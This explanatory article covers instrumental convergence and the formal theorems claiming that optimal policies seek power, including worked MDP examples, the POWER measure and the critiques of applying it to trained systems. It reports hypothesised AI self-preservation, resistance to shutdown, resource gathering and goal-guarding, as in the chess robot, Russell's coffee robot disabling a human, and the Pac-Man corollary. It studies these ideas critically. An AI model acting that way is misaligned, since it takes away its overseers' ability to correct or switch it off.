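# Theorems that optimal policies seek power, and whether they apply to trained AI systems

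## The claim that most goals favour gaining power, and the terms needed to state it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few means, such as survival, resources and influence, serve many different final goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In AI safety, the thesis supports the worry that a capable enough AI system would try to stay switched on and gain control over its surroundings whatever its task, because both would help with almost any task. Between 2019 and 2022, Alex Turner and several co-authors stated part of this thesis mathematically and proved that, in certain formal environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Other writers cited the proofs as support for the worry about real systems, a use Turner has since criticised.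 The disagreement is largely about how far theorems about optimal behaviour apply to the behaviour that training produces.

### The thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard illustration, from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so any action that allows this scores very badly by its goal, and it will try to prevent it. It will also try to get more energy and matter, because they would help it play, and to keep its goal from being changed, because a robot with another goal would play less chess.

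The argument applies to goals other than chess, but it assumes that the robot pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro defended that assumption with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A system able to improve itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility. That means it would weight the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add these up, and choose the action with the highest total.

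Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the system should try to get more resources. The claim is hard to deny in this form, but it assumes that the system has a goal and selects means to it, and that the benefits of the resources outweigh their drawbacks.

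The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, although filing them helps with most things people want. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chance of success across many different final goals and situations. Bostrom held that several such values exist, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

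Bostrom attached qualifications that later accounts often omit. An agent might change its own goals so that trading partners could trust it. An agent without efficient technology might use more resources to expand than it would gain, and the presence of rivals complicates the claim further. But a modest goal gives only limited protection. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

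Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation conflates two claims. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue those things. The first can be true even if the second is false, because an agent with several goals may turn down something that would serve one of them at the expense of the rest.

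Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power plays little explicit part in either Omohundro's or Bostrom's paper. Later authors adopted "power" as an umbrella term, because an agent that survives, holds resources and knows more is better able to achieve whatever goals it has.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without clear hierarchies. Intelligence and domination seem inseparable to us because intelligence helped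 our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so on this view AI systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

That is a good argument against the view that machines will inherit animal instincts. It doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, because the robot has no survival instinct and protects itself only so that it can play chess.

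Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this reply in a Facebook thread under the article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. Russell described a toy environment in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human in it has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, Russell wrote, with no hatred and no built-in instinct anywhere in the design. (This assumes that pressing the button costs the agent less than the risk it removes.)

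LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He compared the worry to fearing cars because somebody could build them without brakes. Zador asked why attacking people should count as optimal, since people retaliate, and a robot strong enough to disregard retaliation could protect its off switch in countless other ways. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the environment as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the disagreement was about whether people can close the gap between a machine's objective and human values, and how much remaining risk they should tolerate.

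The thread settled little, partly because Russell and Zador were talking about different things. Russell had a proof about one environment, designed to make his point, while Zador had an intuition about environments in general. Nobody had a way to work out for what share of objectives, and in what kinds of environment, self-protection would be the best course. Turner, who was already working on the problem, made roughly this complaint in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He wrote that the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, or how probable it is that a system *learns* to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took up the question about optimality in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which cites LeCun and Zador among those who attribute the worry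 to anthropomorphism. Thorstad's less flattering account of the motive is that theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave an earlier formal model, in which the universe is divided into separate regions. An agent allocates resources among the regions, acts in each, and tries to maximise the sum of the values it places on their final states. Suppose that it does not care about one region at all, that it can extract resources there without a net loss, and that those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything at stake there. In the paper's toy example, regions consist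 of bits, which the agent can burn for energy or spend energy to flip. In almost every case, an agent indifferent to a region burns all, or all but one, of its bits. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that readers who already accepted Omohundro's argument would find the theorems trivial. The main limitation is that the model includes "resources" from the start, and having more of them can only widen the agent's choice of actions, so the usefulness of resources is close to being an assumption. The model also treats the agent as a perfect maximiser standing outside its environment. Turner and colleagues did not build resources into their model and used only states, actions and transitions.

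### States, actions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal environment of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (here called the discount rate).

A robot starts in a Hall, where it can take one of two actions: *stop*, which leads to a state called Off, or *climb*, which leads to a Landing. From the Landing it can go *left* into a Kitchen or *right* into a Workshop. These five places are the **states**. Off, Kitchen and Workshop are terminal states, which the robot never leaves. The **transition** probabilities specify where each action leads from each state. Here each action has only one possible result, but in another MDP an action might lead to the wrong room one time in ten. The process is "Markov" because the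 next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The robot has two choices in the Hall and two on the Landing, so it has four possible policies. A **reward function** assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues define rewards this way, while the 2026 text uses a more general definition that attaches them to transitions between states. The reward function in our example assigns 1 to Kitchen, 0.5 to Off, 0.2 to Workshop, and 0 to Hall and Landing. A reward function can assign any number to any state, even a positive one to being off, and this freedom matters a good deal for what the theorems count.

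The robot collects the reward of its current state at every time step, and the **discount rate**, written γ, fixes how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The return of a policy is the discounted total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An **optimal policy** achieves the highest possible return from every state. The robot reaches Off after one step and either room after two, so stopping returns 0.5γ/(1−γ), while climbing and turning left returns γ²/(1−γ). The returns at two discount rates are:

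| Route from the Hall | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Climb, then Kitchen | 8.1 | 0.27 |
| Climb, then Workshop | 1.62 | 0.05 |

When γ is above 0.5, the future counts heavily enough for the optimal policy to climb to the Kitchen. Below 0.5, the extra step is not worth the delay, so the optimal policy switches the robot off.

Three reward functions assign 1 to a single terminal state and 0 to everything else. If the 1 is on Off, stopping is optimal. If it is on the Kitchen or the Workshop, climbing is optimal at any discount rate above zero. So two of these three goals make it optimal to avoid being switched off, although neither rewards staying on in itself. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, and it comes entirely from the layout of the building, in which two of the three places where the robot can end up lie beyond the Landing. Turner and colleagues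 generalised this observation using a formal measure of power, which averages how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions.

### Optimal policies and trained policies

The MDP, the reward function and the discount rate determine which policies are optimal, even if nobody trains a system or ever finds such a policy. In an environment as small as the robot's, a person can work out the optimal policies by hand. Nobody can list all the states in chess, or in an office full of people and computers, so engineers use reinforcement learning instead.

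In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. During training, the network acts, the training program records what happened and what reward followed, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Common methods adjust them to make actions that turned out well more probable. This cycle repeats many times, until the engineers stop training, fix the weights and put the network to use. The resulting trained policy depends on things that are not part of the definition of an optimal policy, such as the initial weights, the situations that happened to come up, the details of the algorithm and when training ended. The initial weights matter especially for today's language models, because developers generally apply reinforcement learning to a network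 that has already learned from an enormous quantity of text.

A trained policy can differ from the optimal policy even in the robot's building. With the first reward function and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy climbs and goes to the Kitchen. But if the initial weights happen to send the robot right whenever it reaches the Landing, then early in training climbing leads to the Workshop and a return of 1.62, while stopping brings 4.5. The updates make stopping more probable, so the robot reaches the Landing less often and may never try the Kitchen. Training then ends with a robot that switches itself off every time, even though the optimal policy for the same reward function avoids shutdown. Engineers know this problem well and have ways to encourage exploration, so the example is not a forecast.

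Another difference is that the definition of an optimal policy includes the reward, whereas a trained network with fixed weights can run without a reward signal. LeCun touched on this in the 2019 debate when he said that AI systems learn in advance and then carry out the task "with no regards to the objective". He was speaking of the systems of the time, and a network might still have acquired its own goals during training. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, therefore warns against assuming that a model trained by simple reinforcement learning has learned the optimal policy and nothing more. Whatever the network pursues internally, if it pursues anything, is distinct from the function that training rewards.

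Turner and colleagues treated optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", but acknowledged that "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal" and left applying the theorems to real systems for future work. They still expected the main conclusions to carry over, because the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal. That is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, but it is weaker than it looks, because a policy can come very close to the best possible average return and still do almost anything in a situation that hardly ever arose in training. A chance to disable its own off switch may well be such a situation.

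## How the theorems define power

The theorems define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view of power. Harris, in *Summary of the sequence*, illustrates this with people who don't yet know what they will want in life. They can still prepare by gaining money, friends and general knowledge, which would help a future janitor as well as a future president. A person in handcuffs has little power in this sense, whatever that person wants. Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a number, POWER, for each state of a Markov decision process (MDP).

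### From average value to POWER

A reward function R represents an agent's goal. The optimal value of a state s, written V*(s), is the best return that any policy can achieve from s under R. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues choose a probability distribution over reward functions and take the mean of V*(s) across it, which they call the average optimal value. Each imagined agent knows its own reward function and acts optimally for it, so only the person doing the calculation is uncertain about the goal.

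The average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The definition of POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

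Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in state s. The weights on the later rewards add up to γ/(1−γ), and the factor in front cancels this sum. POWER is therefore an average reward per time step, starting from the next step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the discount rate.

### Candy now or a choice later

Turner has explained the measure with an environment of five states. From the start state, the agent can go to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*. Once it reaches *candy*, *chocolate* or *hug*, it stays there for good. Each state's reward is a separate random draw, uniform between 0 and 1.

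If n points are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, each 1/(n+1) long on average. The highest point is one gap below 1, so its average value is n/(n+1).

At *candy* the agent has no choices left and receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. At *wait* it can choose the better of two final states, which averages 2/3. At the start it can choose the best of three final states. If γ is close to 1, almost all of the return comes from the final state and the one step spent at *wait* hardly matters, so POWER is about 3/4.

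For smaller γ, the agent at the start compares the candy reward with (1−γ) times the reward of *wait* plus γ times the larger of the rewards of *chocolate* and *hug*. With uniform rewards, the larger of these two values averages 2/3 + γ²/12. When γ is near 0, this average is close to 2/3 because only the next step matters, and the agent has two options there.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ near 1 |
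|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.1 | 74.6 | 0.73 | 3/4 |
| Wait | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Candy | 5 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The robot's building in the previous section has the same layout, with the Hall as the start, Off as *candy* and the Landing as *wait*. So the robot has a POWER of 1/2 when it is switched off, even though it can't do anything, because a random reward function assigns Off a reward of 1/2 on average and the robot still receives it. Under these uniform rewards no state can have a POWER below 1/2, so the differences between states matter more than the numbers themselves.

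### Power-seeking as a comparison

By the definition in the 2021 version of the paper, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. (This alone doesn't make waiting the better choice for most goals, and in some environments the action that seeks more POWER is a detour.)

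The agent's POWER falls whichever action it takes, from 3/4 at the start to 2/3 or 1/2. More generally, when γ approaches 1, an agent's POWER can't rise on average as it moves, because it could already reach from its present state whatever it can reach from the next one, and the delay doesn't reduce the value of getting there. A commenter under Harris's article pointed out the odd consequence that babies would have more power than adults, since every decision in life closes off others. Harris accepted the reasoning. Defining power-seeking as a comparison between actions makes this less of a problem. A person who earns a fortune seeks more POWER than one who burns it, even if neither ends up with more than they had at birth.

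The ranking of two states by POWER can also depend on the discount rate γ. Suppose one room has two final exits, and a corridor leads to another room with three. When γ is near 0, the room with two exits has a POWER of 2/3 and the corridor has only 1/2, because just one state can follow the corridor. When γ is near 1, the corridor has 3/4 and the room with two exits stays at 2/3.

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, saw a similar shift when computing POWER for every cell of a small maze. For a short-sighted agent, all the junctions scored about equally well and the dead ends worst. As the discount rate γ rose towards 0.99, the highest values gathered in a few cells near the centre. The heat maps exaggerate the contrast because each one's colours are scaled to its own highest and lowest values. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one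 step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01. For a very far-sighted agent, the differences that remain come from steps it can't reverse, such as eating the candy or being switched off.

### Which goals go into the average

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, so an unusual distribution can give odd results. If the only reward function in the distribution assigns 1 to *candy* and 0 to everything else, *candy* has a POWER of 1 and *wait* has 0. Turner and colleagues point this out, and their theorems deal with it by comparing each distribution with its reshuffled versions. Tarsney concludes more generally that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, it isn't always possible to rank its options by power.

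The uniform distribution depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the modeller replaces *hug* with two states, *short hug* and *long hug*, each with its own random reward, POWER at *wait* rises from 2/3 to 3/4, even though the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. This problem doesn't arise in a toy environment, where the list of states is part of the definition, but an office or a city has no predefined list.

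### Comparison with empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on a choice of goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information, in bits, that the actions could transmit to those readings. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Like POWER, empowerment measures what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

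Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires someone to choose the number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing with whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. They also give a pair of environments that empowerment can't tell apart. A similar case would be two restaurants that each offer two lunches and two dinners, where one lets the guest combine them freely and the other fixes the dinner based on the lunch. At each meal the guest can bring about two results, so empowerment is one bit in either restaurant, even though the first gives the guest more control over the day. POWER is higher in the first restaurant under uniform rewards because it accounts for the whole sequence of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on sequences might fix this.

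Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a version and find a different fault. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which of two interfaces will respond. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person attain any of the four goals but allows only 13 histories (four goals at three possible times, or no goal), or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

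Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals. POWER does have one, but with uniform rewards it also wrongly rates the board of switches above the useful interface. Given enough time, the person could leave the board in any of its 128 settings, and if each setting has its own random reward, POWER is 128/129 for γ near 1. The useful interface has five resting places, the four goals and the starting point, so its POWER is only 5/6. To rate the interface higher, the distribution has to leave out rewards for switch settings, so somebody must first decide which goals are worth counting.

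### Agents that can't find the best policy

POWER assumes the best policy for every reward function. It therefore has the strange implication that everyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix, using an environment with an enormous number of actions. Half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one other action leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

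With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never find the two special actions. For that agent, the right side offers only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so the left side is better.

The appendix therefore defines a second measure, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow for each reward function, roughly the best it knows about. At the starting point of the same environment, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned everything except the two special actions, it can choose among three final states and scores 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among five and scores 5/6. On this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, without moving. Bostrom included better cognition in his list of things that serve most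 goals, but ordinary POWER can't represent this kind of gain because an optimal agent has nothing left to learn.

Computing the second measure requires knowing what the agent would do under every reward function in the distribution, which is far more than anyone knows about most systems. The measure also gives a strange result for an agent that can pursue only one goal. With uniform rewards, a machine that makes paperclips whatever reward function we draw scores 1/2 everywhere, however much of the world it controls, because its policy never changes. The commenter under Harris's article, thinking of a similar machine, asked why anyone should average over goals that an agent doesn't have. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary POWER, which depends on the position, whichever agent occupies it. Harris replied that a planet converted into computing hardware would have high POWER because makers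 of paperclips, thumbtacks and pencils could all use it for their different goals.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes a different approach to measuring the power of imperfect agents, in this case people. It starts from a model of how a person with a given goal would behave, including habits, mistakes and expectations about others. It uses the model to calculate the probability of attaining each goal, then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while somebody who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has none. POWER, by contrast, averages returns without adjusting for risk.

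### Gaining by giving up options

Giving up options can strengthen a person's position in bargaining, a well-known result that seems to conflict with defining power as a matter of options. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Harris's commenter raised the same objection with a used car.

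POWER measures how good an agent's reachable outcomes are, so this example refutes only the idea that power is the number of moves open to an agent. If the seller gives in when shown the bet, making the bet can seek more POWER than haggling, because it leaves the buyer with the house and $4,000 to spare, which would help with many goals. Harris answered that the balance between limiting oneself and limiting an opponent depends on the case, and described a simulation in which an agent could trap another in a dead-end corridor only by standing at the entrance and giving up its own freedom to move. The agent preferred to keep its freedom, though it placed some value on being able to set the trap.

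Cases where the other side reacts to what the agent is like are harder. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to stab himself on somebody's porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because he gains from seeming unable to choose sensibly. An MDP can include the bloodshot eyes as part of the state, but it can't include a householder who correctly guesses the man's policy and responds to it, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy. POWER also assumes that the agent will choose optimally from every state, while the man needs the householder to doubt that he will.

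### Power over other people

POWER measures only how much one agent could achieve, whereas in everyday speech power often means power over somebody. Other people enter the calculation as part of the environment, through the transition probabilities, so a guard who unlocks a door when asked is treated the same way as a door that opens when pushed. A robot may gain POWER by learning to open a cupboard, which harms nobody, or by disabling its off switch, which takes an option away from its owners. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring what the owners can do as well.

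Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents, but they conjectured that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Harris extended POWER to two agents, representing a human and a dominant AI, and found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete for the same positions. Those results come from small simulated grids, where two agents have little room to avoid each other.

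## What "most reward functions" means and what was proved

An agent with one definite goal has no use for the ability to pursue other goals, so it won't automatically choose a position with high POWER. To connect POWER to behaviour, Turner and colleagues asked how many reward functions make a given action optimal. They proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, keeping options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as giving them up.

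### Optimality probability

Suppose somebody draws a reward function R at random from a distribution D. The optimality probability of an action is the chance that it is optimal for the R that comes up. For action a in state s at discount rate γ:

P_D(s, a, γ) = the probability that at least one optimal policy for R takes action a in state s

Two actions can both be optimal, so these probabilities can add up to more than 1. If every state has the same reward, for instance, every action is optimal.

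The candy environment gives a simple formula. Write C for the reward of *candy*, W for the reward of *wait*, and M for the larger of the rewards of *chocolate* and *hug*. Waiting is optimal when

C ≤ (1−γ)W + γM

If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that C falls below a given number in that range equals that number. The optimality probability of waiting is therefore the average of the right-hand side, which is (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. Waiting is optimal for about half of all goals when γ is near 0, because *wait* and *candy* are equally likely to have the higher reward, and for about two-thirds when γ is near 1, because two of the three final states lie beyond *wait*.

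Like POWER, these figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. Nobody designs a reward function by drawing a separate random number for each state, so a result that held only for uniform rewards would be easy to dismiss.

### Reshuffling the rewards

The early versions of the theorems had this weakness. They required the rewards of different states to be independent draws from one common distribution. Turner has said that he searched on and off for half a year for a way to drop this requirement before noticing that the symmetry used in the old proofs already provided one. The new theorems compare each reward function with reshuffled versions of itself instead of averaging over a single distribution. The set of all these versions is called the reward function's orbit.

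Suppose that γ is near 1, so that only the final state matters, and that *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* have the rewards 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to distribute the three numbers:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Take the candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Take the candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |

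Waiting is optimal in four of the six. The table leaves out the start and *wait*, whose rewards are also reshuffled in the full orbit. If both begin at 0, the full orbit has 20 members. Waiting is better in 12 of them and candy in 6, again a ratio of two to one. In the remaining 2, all three final states have a reward of 0, so the choice doesn't affect the long-run average.

Turner and colleagues define "most" through this kind of count. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution of reward functions, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every distribution D in the class under discussion,

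(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members of D's orbit with f₁ < f₂)

Reshuffling a distribution means reshuffling every reward function in it the same way. A single known reward function also counts as a distribution, so the results don't require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

The definition is demanding in that the inequality must hold in every orbit, whichever reward function the orbit starts from. But a tie satisfies the inequality, so "most" can mean exactly half. The definition also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

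The earlier results follow as a special case. If the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, reshuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The orbit of that joint distribution then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for it.

Comparing POWER across an orbit also addresses the odd result that *candy* has more POWER than *wait* when only *candy* has a reward. The orbit of that reward distribution has five members, one for each state that could hold the reward. *Wait* has more POWER in two of them, *candy* has more in one, and the other two are ties.

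### Keeping options open

The paper's first main result, proposition 6.9, applies at every discount rate. It relies on the fact that a policy's return depends only on which states the agent visits and when. Each policy has a list of discounted visit counts, one for each state, in which a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The return is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward.

Write F(a) for the set of lists available to an agent that takes action a in state s, and F(a′) for the set available after another action a′. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if exchanging certain states in pairs turns every list in F(a′) into one that belongs to F(a). In plain words, whatever pattern of visits the agent could produce after a′, it could produce the same pattern after a, only with different states. When this condition holds, the proposition gives, for every γ from 0 to 1,

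P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ)

and the same inequality for the average POWER of the states that each action leads to. There are two side conditions. For the inequality about optimality, the agent must have no way from s into the states beyond a and a′ except through those actions or exact equivalents of them. For the one about POWER, it must be unable to return to s after taking a′. If a also offers something beyond the copy that would be uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse inequalities are false, which rules out a tie in every orbit.

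The candy environment needs a small change before the proposition applies. Suppose the agent has to spend one step in a *queue* before it gets the candy. Exchanging *queue* with *wait* and *candy* with *chocolate* now turns the only route on the candy side into a route on the other side. Suppose that queueing is strictly better under some reward function R:

(1−γ)R(queue) + γR(candy) > (1−γ)R(wait) + γ × the larger of R(chocolate) and R(hug)

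If we exchange the rewards along with the states, going through *wait* to *chocolate* earns what queueing for candy used to earn, and queueing earns the smaller amount that the route to *chocolate* used to earn. Waiting is now strictly better.

Every reward function that favours queueing therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours waiting. Two different reward functions can't share a partner, because repeating the exchange restores the original. So the orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favour waiting as favour queueing. The other theorems extend the same idea to handle chance and whole distributions.

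Without the queue, the candy environment doesn't meet the condition, because the candy starts giving reward one step earlier than the chocolate. The conclusion can then fail, as it does when γ = 0.4 and the reward function's five values are 10, 10, 10, 9 and 0. This function's orbit has 20 members. Taking the candy is better in 9 of them, waiting is better in 7, and the two tie in 4. When many states are nearly as good as the best one, an agent that discounts future reward heavily often does better by taking the first good state it can stay in.

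### Where far-sighted agents end up

The second main result, theorem 6.13, covers more environments because it depends only on the agent's long-run behaviour. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to setting γ to 1. The reward of a state that the agent only passes through has no effect on this average. The average depends on the long-run outcome, meaning the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Examples of long-run outcomes are staying with the chocolate forever and alternating forever between two rooms, with half the time spent in each.

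Let A and B be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from its present state. Suppose that A contains a copy of B, and that the outcomes in A and B involve no states in common with any remaining outcome that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then

P_D(A, average) ≥most P_D(B, average)

where P_D(A, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest possible average reward ends in A. In the candy environment, B contains only *candy*, while A contains *chocolate* and *hug*. Exchanging *candy* with *chocolate* provides the copy, and the queue is no longer necessary. For the reward function with values 10, 10, 10, 9 and 0, the count now goes the other way: waiting is better in 8 members of the orbit, candy in 2, and the other 10 are ties.

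Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place. If the agent can reach a state x and stay there for good, and could do the same in at least one other state, then

P_D(all long-run outcomes except staying in x, average) ≥most P_D(staying in x, average)

If there is a third state where the agent could settle, the reverse inequality is false. So for any state chosen in advance, average-optimal policies tend not to settle there.

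The 2021 theorems guarantee this tendency for at least half of each orbit, but they don't measure how strong it is. In the candy environment the share is larger because *candy* can be swapped with either *chocolate* or *hug*, so each reward function that strictly favours candy has two partners that favour waiting. Turner and colleagues left open whether a million such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and Turner soon proved that they would. If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least n out of every n + 1 members of each orbit.

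### Pac-Man and the off switch

In the paper's main illustration, Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. Moving left kills him immediately, and moving right continues the game. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the game but drop its scoring, so a reward function may assign any number to any screen. After dying, the agent stays forever in a "game over" state that shows the final position. If it goes elsewhere, it can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that, for most reward functions, it is average-optimal not to end up on this game-over screen, and so not to move left, since moving left leads only there.

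The theorem proves that Pac-Man tends to avoid dying immediately, but not that he tends to survive. Each game-over screen is a separate state, so the thousands of alternatives include many other deaths. A reward function that gives a high reward for one particular death in a far corner also makes it optimal to avoid the ghost for now.

Turner's example from tic-tac-toe has the same structure. In one position, five moves end the game immediately, while a sixth continues it and can lead to five other final positions. If rewards are drawn uniformly and γ is near 1, the sixth move is optimal for half of all reward functions and each of the others for a tenth. Who wins doesn't affect these figures, because a random reward function is as likely to favour a loss as a win.

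The corollary describes where an agent ends up and usually doesn't constrain its route. For example, a robot could idle in the centre of a room forever. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle there, but they may cross the centre on the way to somewhere else. If the model represents shutdown as a state with no exit, however, a robot that enters it stays there, so the robot can avoid ending up shut down only by never entering that state.

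Turner and colleagues conclude from this that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The corollary alone doesn't quite establish this, because shutdown in the model is just one possible end among many, and whether avoiding it involves stopping a person depends on the rest of the environment. The robot must resist if somebody is about to press the switch and it can prevent them, but it can avoid shutdown by carrying on as before if nobody means to press it.

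### When seeking POWER is a detour

It may seem obvious that optimal policies seek POWER, since POWER is an average of optimal values. An appendix to the paper refutes this with a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that seeks more POWER is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and the other for 2/3. (The figures assume uniform rewards and γ approaching 1.)

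One layout that produces these numbers is a crossroads with two roads out. The north road leads to an inn, where a traveller can stay for good or continue to a fork. The north-east road goes straight to the fork, which leads to two villages where the traveller can also settle for good. A traveller at the inn can choose among three permanent homes, which gives a POWER of 3/4. A traveller at the fork can choose between two, which gives 2/3. But going north is only worthwhile if the inn is the best of the three. If one of the villages is better, the traveller should go straight to the fork, because stopping at the inn would mean spending a night in a worse place.

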